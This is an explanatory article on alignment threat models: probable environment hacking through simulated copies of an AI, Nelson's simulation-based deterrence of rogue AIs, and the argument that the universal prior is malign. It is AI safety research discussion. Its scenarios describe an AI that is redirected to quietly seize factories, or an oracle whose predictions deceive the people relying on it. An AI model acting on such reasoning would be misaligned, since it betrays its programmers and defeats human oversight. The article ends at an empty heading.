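# How distant superintelligences could coerce an AI's most probable environment

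## The Arbital page and where the idea came from

Probable environment hacking is a hypothetical attack on an AI by a far more capable mind that has no physical contact with it. The attacker, elsewhere in this universe or in another one, runs a great many simulated copies of the AI. If the AI works this out, it can no longer tell whether it is the original or a copy. If its goals also depend on what causes its observations, it may begin to serve the simulator instead of the people who built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, described the problem in 2015 in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page on Arbital, which was a reference site with many pages on AI alignment. Nobody has observed such an attack. Yudkowsky's argument is about how very capable reasoners would behave if they reasoned in certain ways, and experts disagree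 about how much attention it deserves.

Suppose engineers build an AI to do what its programmers really want. When a programmer types a request, the AI receives only a string of keystroke signals. Yudkowsky calls such inputs sense events, to distinguish them from their causes. The AI has to infer from the keystrokes who is typing and what that person wants. Now suppose it comes to believe that a distant superintelligence is running a million copies of it, each receiving exactly the same keystrokes. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, it will conclude that its typist is almost certainly part of a simulation, with wishes the superintelligence chose. The AI still wants to do what its programmers want, but its belief about who they are has changed.

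### The page and its name

Yudkowsky had published the page by June 2015. Early versions called the problem "Christiano's Hack", after Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who had raised it as a security question. Christiano did not want it named after him. He wrote in the Arbital comments that the issue had been clear to many people before him, probably including Wei Dai and others on a decision theory mailing list, and that he expected to suffer if the name caught on. He supported thinking about weird failure modes, but sympathised with AI researchers who saw this one as a distraction while more ordinary failures remained unsolved.

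Yudkowsky dropped the name, and later versions use "probable environment hacking". Another commenter had pointed to an earlier proposal by Rolf Nelson, so the page now credits Christiano with seeing the problem "in a security context" and Nelson with a less general forerunner. In a small but important revision, Yudkowsky also changed his description of the vulnerable part of the AI from its utility function to its "preference framework", a broader term for whatever determines which outcomes an AI prefers, including any rules by which it learns its goals. The copy on the forum LessWrong lists Yudkowsky (2016) as lead editor and dates the last change to 9 March 2016.

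The page falls under a more general Arbital page, *Modeling distant superintelligences*, where Yudkowsky names three other dangers. An AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence so well that the simulated mind escapes, it might give in to blackmail from a mind it has only imagined, or it might commit "mindcrime" by creating sapient beings inside its model of an alien civilisation.

### Ideas the argument borrows

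Yudkowsky expected the attack to work by default if three conditions held. They concern how the local AI (the one on Earth) reasons, what it believes about distant superintelligences, and what its preferences refer to. Most of the terms needed to state these conditions are older than the Arbital page.

The simulation argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If advanced civilisations commonly run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, then simulated people far outnumber the rest, and anyone who cannot tell the difference should think it likely that they live in a simulation. (Bostrom leaves two ways out: such civilisations may almost never arise, or may almost never run the simulations.)

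The step from "there are copies of me" to "I am probably a copy" needs a further principle. The best-known defence of such a principle is Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In Elga's story, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The message says that the Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that the duplicate is reading the same message at the same moment, and that the Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being the original and to being the duplicate, and so should surrender.

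The argument for an even split uses a coin toss. Experimenters duplicate a sleeping man called Al and, independently, toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads. When Al wakes, his credence in heads should still be 10 percent. It should also be 10 percent on the supposition that he is Al, since the toss has no bearing on who he is. Elga's third claim, the controversial one, is that his credence in heads should be 10 percent if he learns that either he is Al and the coin fell heads, or he is the duplicate and it fell tails. Elga defends this with a variant in which the experimenters let only one of the two wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes knows no more about the coin than Al did the night before, so his credence should not change. Only one set of credences satisfies all three claims: 45 percent each for "Al, tails" and "duplicate, tails", and 5 percent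 each for the two heads cases. His credence that he is Al should therefore be one half.

Some critics reply that the third claim already assumes the even split it is supposed to establish. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects more broadly to principles of this kind. He argues that they usually treat uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, as if it were risk, where the odds are known, and that they tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical situations.

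Even if Elga is right, the principle only divides credence evenly among indistinguishable observers within a single possible world. Elga calls the stronger version, which would extend the even split to observers in different possible worlds, absurd. The principle therefore doesn't determine how likely a world with copies is in the first place. If an AI gives a 1 percent chance to a world containing a million copies of itself, and doesn't raise that figure because of the number of copies, then by Elga's principle it should put just under 1 percent on being a copy, rather than being nearly certain of it.

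Elga was also "not entirely comfortable" with his own conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and due for torture if it *does* surrender. The Force could answer with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

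The other borrowed ideas concern the design of the AI. Yudkowsky's example of a preference framework that refers to causes is "do what I mean" (DWIM), the design of the AI at the start of this section. An AI that only wanted a certain button signal to arrive would care about a sense event, whereas a DWIM system cares about the people behind the signal, so it needs some way of reasoning about them and about its own place among them. Naturalized induction is reasoning about the world by an agent that treats itself as a physical part of it. For such an agent, "which of these machines am I?" is a factual question like any other. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists realistic world-models and decision theory among the problems to solve in order to build highly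 reliable agents.

The usual contrast is with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI is a cartesian agent, meaning that its hypotheses are directly about its own inputs and outputs, as if it stood outside the world and watched through a window. Each hypothesis is a computer program that could have produced the inputs so far, and a program of length ℓ bits gets a starting weight of

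2^(−ℓ)

so that every extra bit halves the weight, and a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 as much. This weighting is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is a later exposition of Christiano's 2016 argument that agents inside some of those programs could steer the predictions.

The last source of the idea is logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it also settles the output of every accurate model of itself. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with two players in separate rooms, each with perfect copies of both their brains. Each can run the whole negotiation alone, confident that the other is reaching the same conclusion, without exchanging any messages. The same reasoning could give a superintelligence a motive to simulate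 an AI it will never meet. If the AI can predict the superintelligence well enough, it will believe in the simulations if the superintelligence decides to run them, and not otherwise.

### Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI

In an August 2007 post to the SL4 mailing list, eight years before Yudkowsky's page, Rolf Nelson proposed using simulations against an AI. In his version, a friendly AI runs the simulations and a dangerous AI is the target.

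Nelson's proposal involves two possible futures for the year 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. Nelson proposed that somebody in 2007 make a public and credible promise about what they will do if the friendly AI is built. In 2050 or so, they will have it create a copy of the rogue AI, with all the beliefs and observations that the rogue would have had. They will shut the copy down before it finishes its calculation if it tries to destroy mankind, and otherwise let it finish. The rogue AI of 2040 has read the internet, including the promise, so it cannot be sure that it is not the copy.

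He soon had a second version, in which people promise to ask the friendly AI afterwards which promise would have worked best, and then to act as though they had made that promise all along. A November 2007 post limits this open-ended commitment. Keeping the promise should use no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's later resources, and making it should raise humanity's expected utility by at least 0.00001 of its value. Lowering the chance of destruction from 50 percent to just under 49.9995 percent would be enough.

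Nelson came across Elga's paper that December. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he noted its similarity to his own proposal and guessed that Elga would not surrender if actually put in Dr. Evil's position. Nelson had already worked out the arithmetic of his proposal in an October draft on the same blog.

In the draft, Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed and Bob would build a rogue by mistake, but nobody can find this out in time, so they agree to toss a coin for the job. The rogue would be AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on its computing time and program length, which cares only about its reward signal. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build the same AIXI-tl inside a simulation and feed it exactly what it would have observed if Bob had won.

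Nelson sets the value to the rogue of a full takeover at 1. Restraint is worth 0.999: the rogue still seizes control and secures its reward, but leaves people reasonable autonomy wherever this poses no substantial risk to it. A simulated rogue that attempts a full takeover gets switched off and scores 0. If *p* is the rogue's credence that it is in Alice's simulation, then

- a takeover is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*;
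- restraint is worth 0.999, whoever won the toss.

Holding back gives the rogue AI a higher expected reward once *p* exceeds 0.001. This threshold equals the fraction of its reward that the AI gives up by holding back, so if it had to give up a tenth, it would need to be more than 10 percent confident that it was in the simulation.

Nelson expresses the 0.001 as about 10 bits, because AIXI-tl weighs its hypotheses by program length. The program in which Alice won and the program in which Bob won have the same laws of physics and the same history up to the toss, and both results of the toss take equally long to write down. The programs differ mainly in the instruction for finding AIXI-tl in the world. If Bob won, the instruction is something like "the first powerful AI ever to exist". If Alice won, it is something like "the second". If the second instruction is 9 bits longer, the odds of being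 in the simulation are 1 to 512, and restraint is clearly the better choice. If it is 10 bits longer, the odds are 1 to 1,024, and restraint is slightly the worse choice. Nine bits is a fair amount of room for the difference between "first" and "second", which is why such a distant promise could influence AIXI-tl in theory.

The result is still fragile because AIXI-tl treats any scenario it cannot compute as giving zero reward forever. It would therefore disregard a simulation running on a machine too powerful for it to predict, and continue the takeover. To avoid this, Alice's friendly AI has to be transparent to the rogue, which Nelson admitted might be hard to arrange. He also noticed that if the designers had scaled rewards from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the same agent would seek out the scenarios it could not compute.

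### Why the plan might fail

Nelson offered the scheme as a possible last line of defence. He thought it had a small chance of success but was perhaps worth trying, given the stakes. In December 2007 he listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its builders, convinced that their own world is real, might program that belief into it as an axiom. Its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or include a rule against giving in to manipulation whatever the consequences. Or it might make many simulated copies of itself, which is Dr. Evil's countermeasure in Elga's brain race.

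*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson's updated list, says more about what could go wrong on the human side. After a good outcome, people might not bother to run the simulation, or it might take too many resources. The simulated rogue might escape, or people might by then have ethical rules against creating minds for such a purpose. A promise made today might also have no effect on what anyone does later. Another entry bears directly on Yudkowsky's problem, because it suggests that other simulation arguments might outweigh the friendly one in the AI's calculations. An AI that takes simulators seriously has no reason to consider only Alice's, and some other simulator may be running far more copies.

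In the sharpest reply, posted on LessWrong in 2010, a commenter argued that a rogue AI has an incentive to make itself unresponsive to such threats before it first looks at the outside world. Anyone who later simulates the AI will find that it has already done this and that threats are useless. The counterargument in the same discussion was that the simulator could carry out the threat anyway. In that case the unresponsive AI scores nothing whenever it is in the simulation, and ignoring threats is worthwhile only if the chance of being in the real world, multiplied by the value of a takeover, exceeds the value of restraint. With Nelson's numbers, that chance must be above 0.999, the same threshold as before. It remains in dispute whether a simulator would keep punishing AIs that it knows cannot respond.

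Others in the discussion doubted that the threat would matter to most rogue AIs. One that wants as many real paperclips as possible may not count simulated ones. It would then go ahead as if it were in the real world, since nothing it did in a simulation would matter to it. Nelson's rogue AI is easier to deter because it wants to finish a calculation, which it can do just as well inside a simulation. Even so, the proposal has kept some currency, and *Message to Any Future AI*, a later paper, includes it under the name "Rolf Nelson's attack".

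### Christiano's 2011 post

Nelson's simulator changes what the rogue can expect to get but not the rogue's goal. In Yudkowsky's version, the simulator changes what the goal refers to. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), a blog post of 15 December 2011, is an early statement of that danger. It examines attempts to define a human being, or a human being's values, in purely mathematical terms. Such attempts often rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Their proponents hope that the shortest program to reproduce a record of someone's behaviour will amount to a description of that person.

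If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program may just describe the universe, and the definition would then isolate nothing about the human. In a more worrying case, another agent with far greater resources simulates the person and controls the simulated surroundings. That agent can then influence what the definition yields without the simulated person noticing, and it has a motive to do so if it realises that others are relying on the definition. Christiano considered changing the complexity measure and the underlying model of computation. Some of these changes might address particular hazards, but he found no general fix.

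## How simulated copies could redirect an AI

In Yudkowsky's version of the danger, an AI is vulnerable if it wonders who is typing at its keyboard and cares about the answer. The attack doesn't require a mathematical definition of a person. It has five steps, all of which take place in the local AI's own reasoning.

1. The AI starts to think about distant superintelligences, perhaps while working on something harmless. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations.
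2. It concludes that one of these superintelligences is probably running a great many copies of it, or of AIs so similar that it could not tell by introspection which one it is.
3. It decides that it is probably one of the copies.
4. It revises its explanation of its inputs. The keystrokes now seem to come from simulated programmers, whom the superintelligence designed.
5. It acts on its preferences, which refer to those programmers.

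Suppose a programmer types "tidy up the company's files" to an AI built to do what its programmers really want. The AI's response depends on who it thinks typed the request and why. If it thinks the typist is an employee on Earth, it sorts the files. If it thinks the typist is a character in a simulation, it tries to work out what that character wants, and may conclude that it should quietly take control of the world's factories. The original AI has the same program and inputs as its simulated copies, so it does whatever they do, and if they take control of simulated factories, it takes control of real ones.

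For this to benefit the superintelligence, the AI must also work out which wishes the superintelligence would have given the simulated programmers. The Arbital page does not explain how the AI would do so. The AI could rely only on its own model of a mind far more capable than itself.

The superintelligence controls what the AI's surroundings probably are, and the AI's behaviour follows from that. The AI believes that it is doing its job. The superintelligence makes no threat, so this is different from blackmail, which Yudkowsky lists as a separate danger. One reader asked in the comments on Arbital whether the title meant "coerce behavior" or "determine environment", and the second is closer.

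### What the attack depends on

Yudkowsky expected the attack to succeed by default if three things are true of the local AI:

- it uses naturalized induction, or something similar, to reason about the causes of its sense events;
- it thinks that distant superintelligences are likely to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in Earth's future light cone, meaning every place and time that events here could still affect;
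- it has a preference framework that somebody can manipulate by changing its beliefs about its environment.

The third step fails without naturalized induction, which Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* describes as an open problem. An AI that cannot ask which of a million identical machines it is might believe the copies exist and still never consider that it could be one of them. Yudkowsky's early wording, preserved in LessWrong's revision history, mentioned only naturalized induction. He later added "or some similar framework", which makes the condition easier to meet.

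The second step fails if the AI believes that distant superintelligences have no reason to influence it. A superintelligence that cared only about its own galaxy would gain nothing by influencing an AI on Earth, and one that weighed only the physical effects of its actions would have no reason to try, because those effects don't reach Earth. The AI might still expect some simulations, perhaps run for research, but it would have no reason to think that their makers had designed the simulated programmers to redirect it. The attack depends on what the AI believes, so an AI that is wrong about superintelligences may be just as vulnerable as one that is right. An AI that cannot model such minds, or cannot consider logical decision theories, is safe from this attack.

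The last step fails if the AI's goals depend only on sense events. An AI that only wants to receive a certain button signal still wants that signal if it comes to believe a simulated finger is pressing the button.

The button-signal AI could still be manipulated in another way. An EA Forum entry based on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes "anthropic capture", a control method in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation behaves in ways it expects the simulators to reward. A distant superintelligence could use this method by sending the button signal only to simulated copies of the AI that behave as it wishes. The AI's goal would stay the same, as in Nelson's proposal, but it would have a new reason to obey the superintelligence.

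### Why no signal needs to arrive

Nothing travels from the superintelligence to Earth. Yudkowsky attributes the immediate harm to the local AI's own model of the superintelligence, and an AI with a bad enough model could go wrong in a universe with no superintelligences. Logical decision theory explains why a real superintelligence would run copies even though such an AI could go wrong without them.

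Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* includes a puzzle called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A man is dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers to take him to town if he promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The man values his life at $1,000,000, but nobody can enforce the promise, and he doesn't value keeping promises for its own sake. Once he is in town, paying can't cause the rescue, because it has already happened. If he considers only the causal effects of his actions, he would keep the money, and the driver, who can see this in advance, leaves him in the desert. If he instead follows logical decision theory, he chooses as if his decision also determines the driver's prediction, so he would pay, and the driver therefore takes him to town.

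The superintelligence is in the hitchhiker's position, the AI on Earth is in the driver's, and running the copies corresponds to paying the $1,000. Running them can't physically affect what the AI on Earth believes, just as paying can't affect a ride that is already over. But an AI that predicts accurately will expect the copies only if the superintelligence would run them.

Functional decision theory, one member of the logical family, expresses this as a formula. The agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to everything it might observe. The value of a policy π is

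Σ U(o) × P(o, supposing that the agent's algorithm outputs π)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and U(o) is how much the agent values each of them. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value. When a superintelligence supposes that its algorithm outputs "run the copies", it also supposes that any accurate model of it, including one inside an AI on Earth, gives the same output.

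Nobody has a general method for working out what follows from such a supposition. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the theory requires an agent to imagine a mathematical function giving an output it does not actually give, but provides no way to calculate probabilities on that basis. The theory's proponents acknowledge this as their main open question. The gap matters here because the superintelligence's whole influence over Earth depends on that one term. According to Arbital, it is also unclear whether timeless decision theory, an older version, can handle anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. This case is more complicated, because the local AI has at best a rough sketch of the superintelligence's algorithm.

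If the link does hold, the superintelligence has a strong incentive to run the simulations. It could gain control of the whole future light cone of AIs like the one on Earth, and Yudkowsky expected the simulations to use very few resources by comparison. As an invented example, suppose the copies use a billionth of the resources that control would bring. Running them is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of control by more than one in a billion.

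The superintelligence would do even better if it could bluff, making the AI expect the copies without ever running them, just as the hitchhiker would prefer to get the ride and keep his money. But a bluff works only on a poor predictor. A good predictor would see through it, expect no copies, and keep serving its programmers, so the superintelligence has to run the copies to influence it.

### How much the number of copies matters

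The Arbital page gives no figure for how many copies the attack would take. The following example shows how much this number depends on the AI's rule for reasoning about its own existence. Let *q* be the AI's credence that a superintelligence is running N copies of it, and assume there is exactly one unsimulated AI.

One possible rule gives a hypothesis extra weight in proportion to the number of observers it contains who are in the AI's situation. The hypothesis without copies has one such observer and a weight of 1 − *q*. The hypothesis with copies has N + 1 of them and a weight of *q*(N + 1), of which *q*N belongs to the copies. The total is 1 + *q*N, so the AI's credence that it is in a simulation is

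*q*N / (1 + *q*N)

If *q* is 0.01 and N is one million, this comes to 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

A different rule leaves *q* alone, so that only Elga's even split applies. The credence is then

*q*N / (N + 1)

which is still about 0.01 for the same numbers.

The rule that yields 0.9999 is called the self-indication assumption. It treats the AI as something that might never have existed and that had more chances to exist if there are more copies. The rule that yields 0.01 assumes that an AI in this situation would have existed either way, so its existence is no evidence about how many there are. Under the self-indication assumption, a superintelligence can overcome almost any doubt by running more copies. If the AI gives the copies a one-in-a-billion chance of existing, a billion copies bring it to even odds that it is one of them. Under the other rule, its credence that it is a copy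 can never exceed *q*, so the attack works only if the AI is already nearly sure that the copies exist.

Both rules have awkward consequences. Suppose a fair coin decides whether one person or a million people exist, all in identical rooms. The self-indication assumption implies that anyone who wakes up in such a room should be almost certain that there are a million. Critics object that similar reasoning would let a philosopher settle questions of cosmology without astronomical observations.

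The rule that disregards numbers gives a poor answer in a more everyday case. A coin decides whether one of ten patients gets a blue wristband or all ten do. A patient who finds she has a blue band should suspect that everyone has one, but under this rule she stays at even odds, because somebody would have a blue band in either case. A common fix is to treat each observer as a random member of some wider group, such as all the patients. The AI's answer then depends on which group is used. If the group includes a trillion other observers, a million copies make the AI's situation about a million times more common, and its credence returns to about 0.9999.

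Both formulas rely on that even split. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept it as a sensible default but argue that Elga did not prove it. In one variant of Elga's coin story, only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. If Al would have been 90 percent confident of being Al had both woken, then "Al and heads" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "duplicate and tails" has the same probability, 0.1 × 0.9. When he learns that one of these is true, his credence in heads should rise from 10 percent to 50 percent. Elga claims it should stay at 10 percent, but that happens only if he began with an even split. In correspondence with Azhar and colleagues, Elga replied that one could accept the 10 percent claim as a premise that is plausible in its own right, but they do not find it plausible.

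An AI that favoured the hypothesis that it is the original would therefore not be contradicting itself, but Elga would still call it unreasonable. He borrows a story from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that they are all receiving experiences from a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". Elga allows people to dismiss the ordinary sceptical idea that nearly everything they believe is false. The maintenance man can't so easily dismiss the worry that he is one of the brains, because it fits everything he knows about the world and leaves open only where in it he is. An AI that accurately predicts the existence of its copies would be in much the same position.

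### Whether the belief would be a mistake

Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, a comment on Yudkowsky's page, distinguished two levels of severity. In the "weak regime", beliefs about simulations lead the AI to make a few errors, which people can correct as they occur, limiting the total damage. Christiano still considered this a very hard constraint, because the errors could appear in all of an AI's prediction systems at the same time and last until a human intervened. He added that many less exotic problems impose a similar constraint on engineers.

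In the "strong regime", the AI is, say, 99.999 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano agreed that this would be dire but classed it as a failure of learning, because an AI that has wrongly expected to be in a simulation a hundred times should learn to doubt that expectation.

Whether an AI's experience can make it less sure that it is in a simulation depends on what it expects a simulation to look like. Suppose it starts out 99.999 percent sure, which is odds of about 100,000 to 1, and thinks each day in a simulation has a 10 percent chance of revealing it. After about 110 uneventful days, the odds are even. But if the AI expects a simulation to look exactly like Earth until it takes some decisive action, uneventful days before then aren't evidence either way, and the odds don't change. A superintelligence that understood this would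 keep its copies' lives as ordinary as possible.

In reply, Yudkowsky questioned whether the belief is an error. If the AI is vulnerable only when it correctly forecasts that a superintelligence is running millions of copies, he would expect the superintelligence to run them, since simulating an AI that has not yet undergone an intelligence explosion takes very little computing power. The superintelligence can get around a repair that removes only false beliefs by making the belief true, so a repair must work even if the copies exist.

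This is a good objection to any safeguard that relies on giving the AI a more accurate picture of the universe. It does not show that any superintelligence would run the copies. That still depends on the unfinished decision theory. The objection also leaves out the difference between believing that a million copies of you exist and believing that you are one of them. Running the copies makes the first belief true, but the AI on Earth is still mistaken if it holds the second, even though the copies reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning and are right. Its makers need to control only the AI on Earth, and they can't correct its mistake by telling it where it is if the copies receive the same message.

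Another comment by Christiano seems to answer Yudkowsky. He thought that calling such beliefs true or false took too much philosophy for granted, and that an AI that began by giving every observer equal weight would already have failed critically at learning. On this view, engineers should judge an AI's starting assumptions by how well it learns. Azhar and colleagues' result supports him to the extent that logic alone does not require an even split.

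He also pointed out that AIXI would not be so certain. Its hypotheses include every computable way of predicting its inputs, and some fairly simple ones don't depend on the simulation argument. Suppose one of these starts with a millionth of the combined weight of all the simulation hypotheses. It keeps that share as long as it and they predict the inputs equally well. Adding copies can't shrink the share without limit, because the weights of all the programs never add up to more than 1. Christiano left open whether AIXI would put the chance of being in a simulation at 50 percent or 99.999 percent, and insisted only that it would stay below a percentage with more than twenty nines. That rules out the unlimited confidence that ever more copies would produce under the self-indication assumption, but not the strong regime, for which Christiano's example was an AI that is 99.999 percent sure.

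## The related argument that the universal prior is malign

In 2016 Christiano published a second argument about distant agents misleading an AI. It concerns the universal prior, the weighting that AIXI uses. He argued that if people relied on this prior for an important decision, agents living inside some of its programs might control much of the prediction, which would make the prior malign. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index page last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts that extend or dispute the argument.

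In Christiano's example, engineers attach a camera to an AI and record a long string of bits from the camera. The AI keeps every program whose output matches the string so far and uses what these programs output next to predict the next bits, giving shorter programs more weight. The engineers use the predictions to make economically significant decisions.

One of the surviving programs is honest. It describes our universe and how to find the camera in it. The laws of physics may be simple, but the camera is an arbitrary object on one planet among a great many, so the instructions for finding it could be long. That leaves room for a shorter program to match the string equally well. Christiano thought some of the shorter ones would work like this:

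1. A short program describes a universe with simple laws and runs it for a very long time. Life evolves there, and eventually consequentialists control most of that universe.
2. The program has an output rule, which turns events in the universe into a string of bits. "Read this cell at regular intervals" would be enough.
3. The consequentialists discover that their physics is simple. They infer that programs describing their universe have a lot of weight in the universal prior, so their own actions affect the predictions of anyone who uses it.
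4. They work out which features of their universe the simplest output rules would read, and take control of those features. This may cost them very little.
5. They work out who is using the prior to make important decisions, and make those features spell out what such a user will observe. Their program goes on predicting correctly.
6. When the important decision arrives, they change the output to favour the choice they want.

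*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's 2020 exposition, answers the objection that a program which predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one which only predicts honestly. The program contains only some physics and an output rule. Agents who evolve as the program runs devise the plan to cheat, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length.

Xu also shows how an indirect program can be the shortest one. He invents a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any long program in the new language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run that. This also bypasses any safety features the new language might have. Similarly, the shortest way to describe our universe could be to describe a simple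 universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

### How short the malign program might be

Xu made rough guesses about length, using as his simple universe Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. In a favourable programming language, the rules take about 6 bytes. He allowed 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the output rule, for a total of 16, and widened the range to between 10 and 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he thought the observations identifying a particular important decision, made with a particular version of the prior, would take at least a million bytes.

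Nobody knows whether any 8-byte pattern in the Game of Life leads to intelligent life. The comparison with a million bytes is also weaker than it looks, because simple laws can generate any amount of data, so the honest program can be shorter than the observations. The malign program's advantage depends on how much longer the honest program is. If the difference is 20 bits, the malign program starts with about a million times the weight of the honest one, and it keeps that advantage as long as both predict correctly.

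The main reason to expect such a difference is what Christiano called the anthropic update. Suppose a program could read any of a trillion streams of data from our universe, and only a thousand of them feed into important decisions. The honest program has to pick out one stream from a trillion, which takes about 40 bits. The consequentialists care only about the thousand, so they can divide their effort among those, and picking out one takes only about 10 bits. They save about 30 bits, which multiplies their weight by about a billion.

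The consequentialists can also be selective about which version of the prior they target. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so there are many universal priors, and each favours different universes. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version that suits a given group of consequentialists, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. Targeting only those decisions in those universes would gain them 30 to 40 bits in total. *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), a post about what would make an AI's reasoning trustworthy, similarly cites malign prior arguments as evidence that the choice of language, which the theory leaves open, can be important.

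### One short description instead of many copies

The Arbital attack relies on copies that outnumber the original AI. In Christiano's argument, a single simulation can be enough, provided the program leading to it is short. The consequentialists may not even have to simulate the AI if they can work out the bits it will receive.

The two attacks also differ in that probable environment hacking changes what an AI's goals refer to, while a malign prior corrupts its forecasts. A malign prior therefore threatens even the AI whose only goal is a button signal. A program that has predicted correctly for years could then falsely predict that the signal will arrive only if the AI hands over control of a factory.

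A story in David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) combines features of both. In the story, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict honestly, and a neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. People ask the oracle how likely it is that their president will look back in ten years and approve of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

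By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the president would be pleased. But the oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because running millions of short simulations containing only an oracle and its observations would take little compute. The likely motive for running them is to influence real oracles. The oracle estimates what the simulators want and finds that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than humanity's. Simulators with those values would show the oracle a disappointed president after a war and a satisfied one after a surrender. The oracle predicts accordingly, and people who trust it surrender.

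A farmer whose planet is coming under the aliens' control objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. The farmer and the oracle have different evidence about where they are, so an honest oracle can give answers that are reasonable from its position but disastrous for the people who asked.

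Matolcsi concludes that the universal prior is not essential to the argument. His simulators live in a large universe and run many simulations, while Christiano's live in a universe with a short description and may run just one, in a place that is easy to specify. Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is needed only if reality is infinite, because each situation then contains infinitely many oracles and we need a rule for weighting them. Otherwise he considers the two arguments the same.

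This makes the danger more general, since an AI could be vulnerable without using anything like the universal prior. But it also brings back the dispute over whether more copies should make the oracle more confident that it is one of them.

Both versions also assume that the simulators' influence pushes in one direction. If many groups with different aims try to sway the same decision, their efforts might cancel out, and they might foresee this and not try. Xu replied that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe could dominate any given version of the prior. Even 100 equally influential groups could agree to each act with a 1 percent chance, so they would rarely interfere with each other.

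### Whether the inhabitants could control the output

A critic of Christiano's fourth step modelled the programs as machines with three kinds of tape, for input, work and output. The simulated universe unfolds on the work tapes, and the machine writes its predictions on the output tape. The machine never reads the output tape, so nothing written there affects the work tapes, and the inhabitants can't find out by experiment what the machine is writing. For every machine that writes a 1 in response to some event, there is an equally short one that writes a 0. The critic concluded that the inhabitants could not deliberately send a message.

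Christiano answered that the honest program has the same problem, because very few output rules read one particular camera on Earth. The consequentialists succeed if the rules that read something under their control have more combined weight than the rules that read the camera. They can improve their chances by writing the same message in many places. For example, they could arrange star-sized clumps of matter, run experiments at energies that never occur naturally, or build a quadrillion cameras. If an output rule swaps their ones and zeros, its string won't match the observations and that program is ruled out, but the others are unaffected.

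The critic had a second point, which is harder to answer. A program could make the anthropic update directly, with an instruction such as "produce the strings that matter to important decision-makers", and it would need no inhabitants who might later cheat. The critic gave a best guess in bits for each thing that the two programs would have to specify:

| Requirement | Bits |
|---|---|
| Consequentialists evolve | 18 |
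| The machine has not yet started writing output | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 |
| They decide to cheat at the crucial moment | 5 |
| **Total for the malign program** | **96** |
| **Direct program without consequentialists** | **30** |

On these figures the direct program has 2^66 times the weight of the malign one, and the attack fails.

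Christiano disputed two parts of the estimate. The 20 bits for the last two decisions imply that only about one civilisation in a million would try to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". He also thought that a simpler program than the direct one could search possible universes for whatever conspicuous patterns are easiest to describe, rather than for important decisions. Consequentialists who wanted to be found would build those patterns. This search would replace the first three rows of the table. The critic accepted that it would save a significant number of bits, and tentatively put the two kinds of search within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

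They had narrowed the disagreement to whether it is easier to describe an important stream of data or a signal that somebody built to be noticed. Nobody has written either program, and the critic's estimate for the direct program alone ranged from 18 to 100 bits, so estimates like these can't settle which side has more weight.

Christiano was less confident that the inhabitants would have a motive to influence decisions. Nobody could run all the programs in the universal prior, so people could only reason about what the programs would output. The inhabitants could therefore influence a decision only if somebody's reasoning about them was accurate enough to depend on what they chose. The Arbital attack also assumes that somebody's reasoning would be this accurate, which is unproven.

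### Whether they could find anyone to deceive

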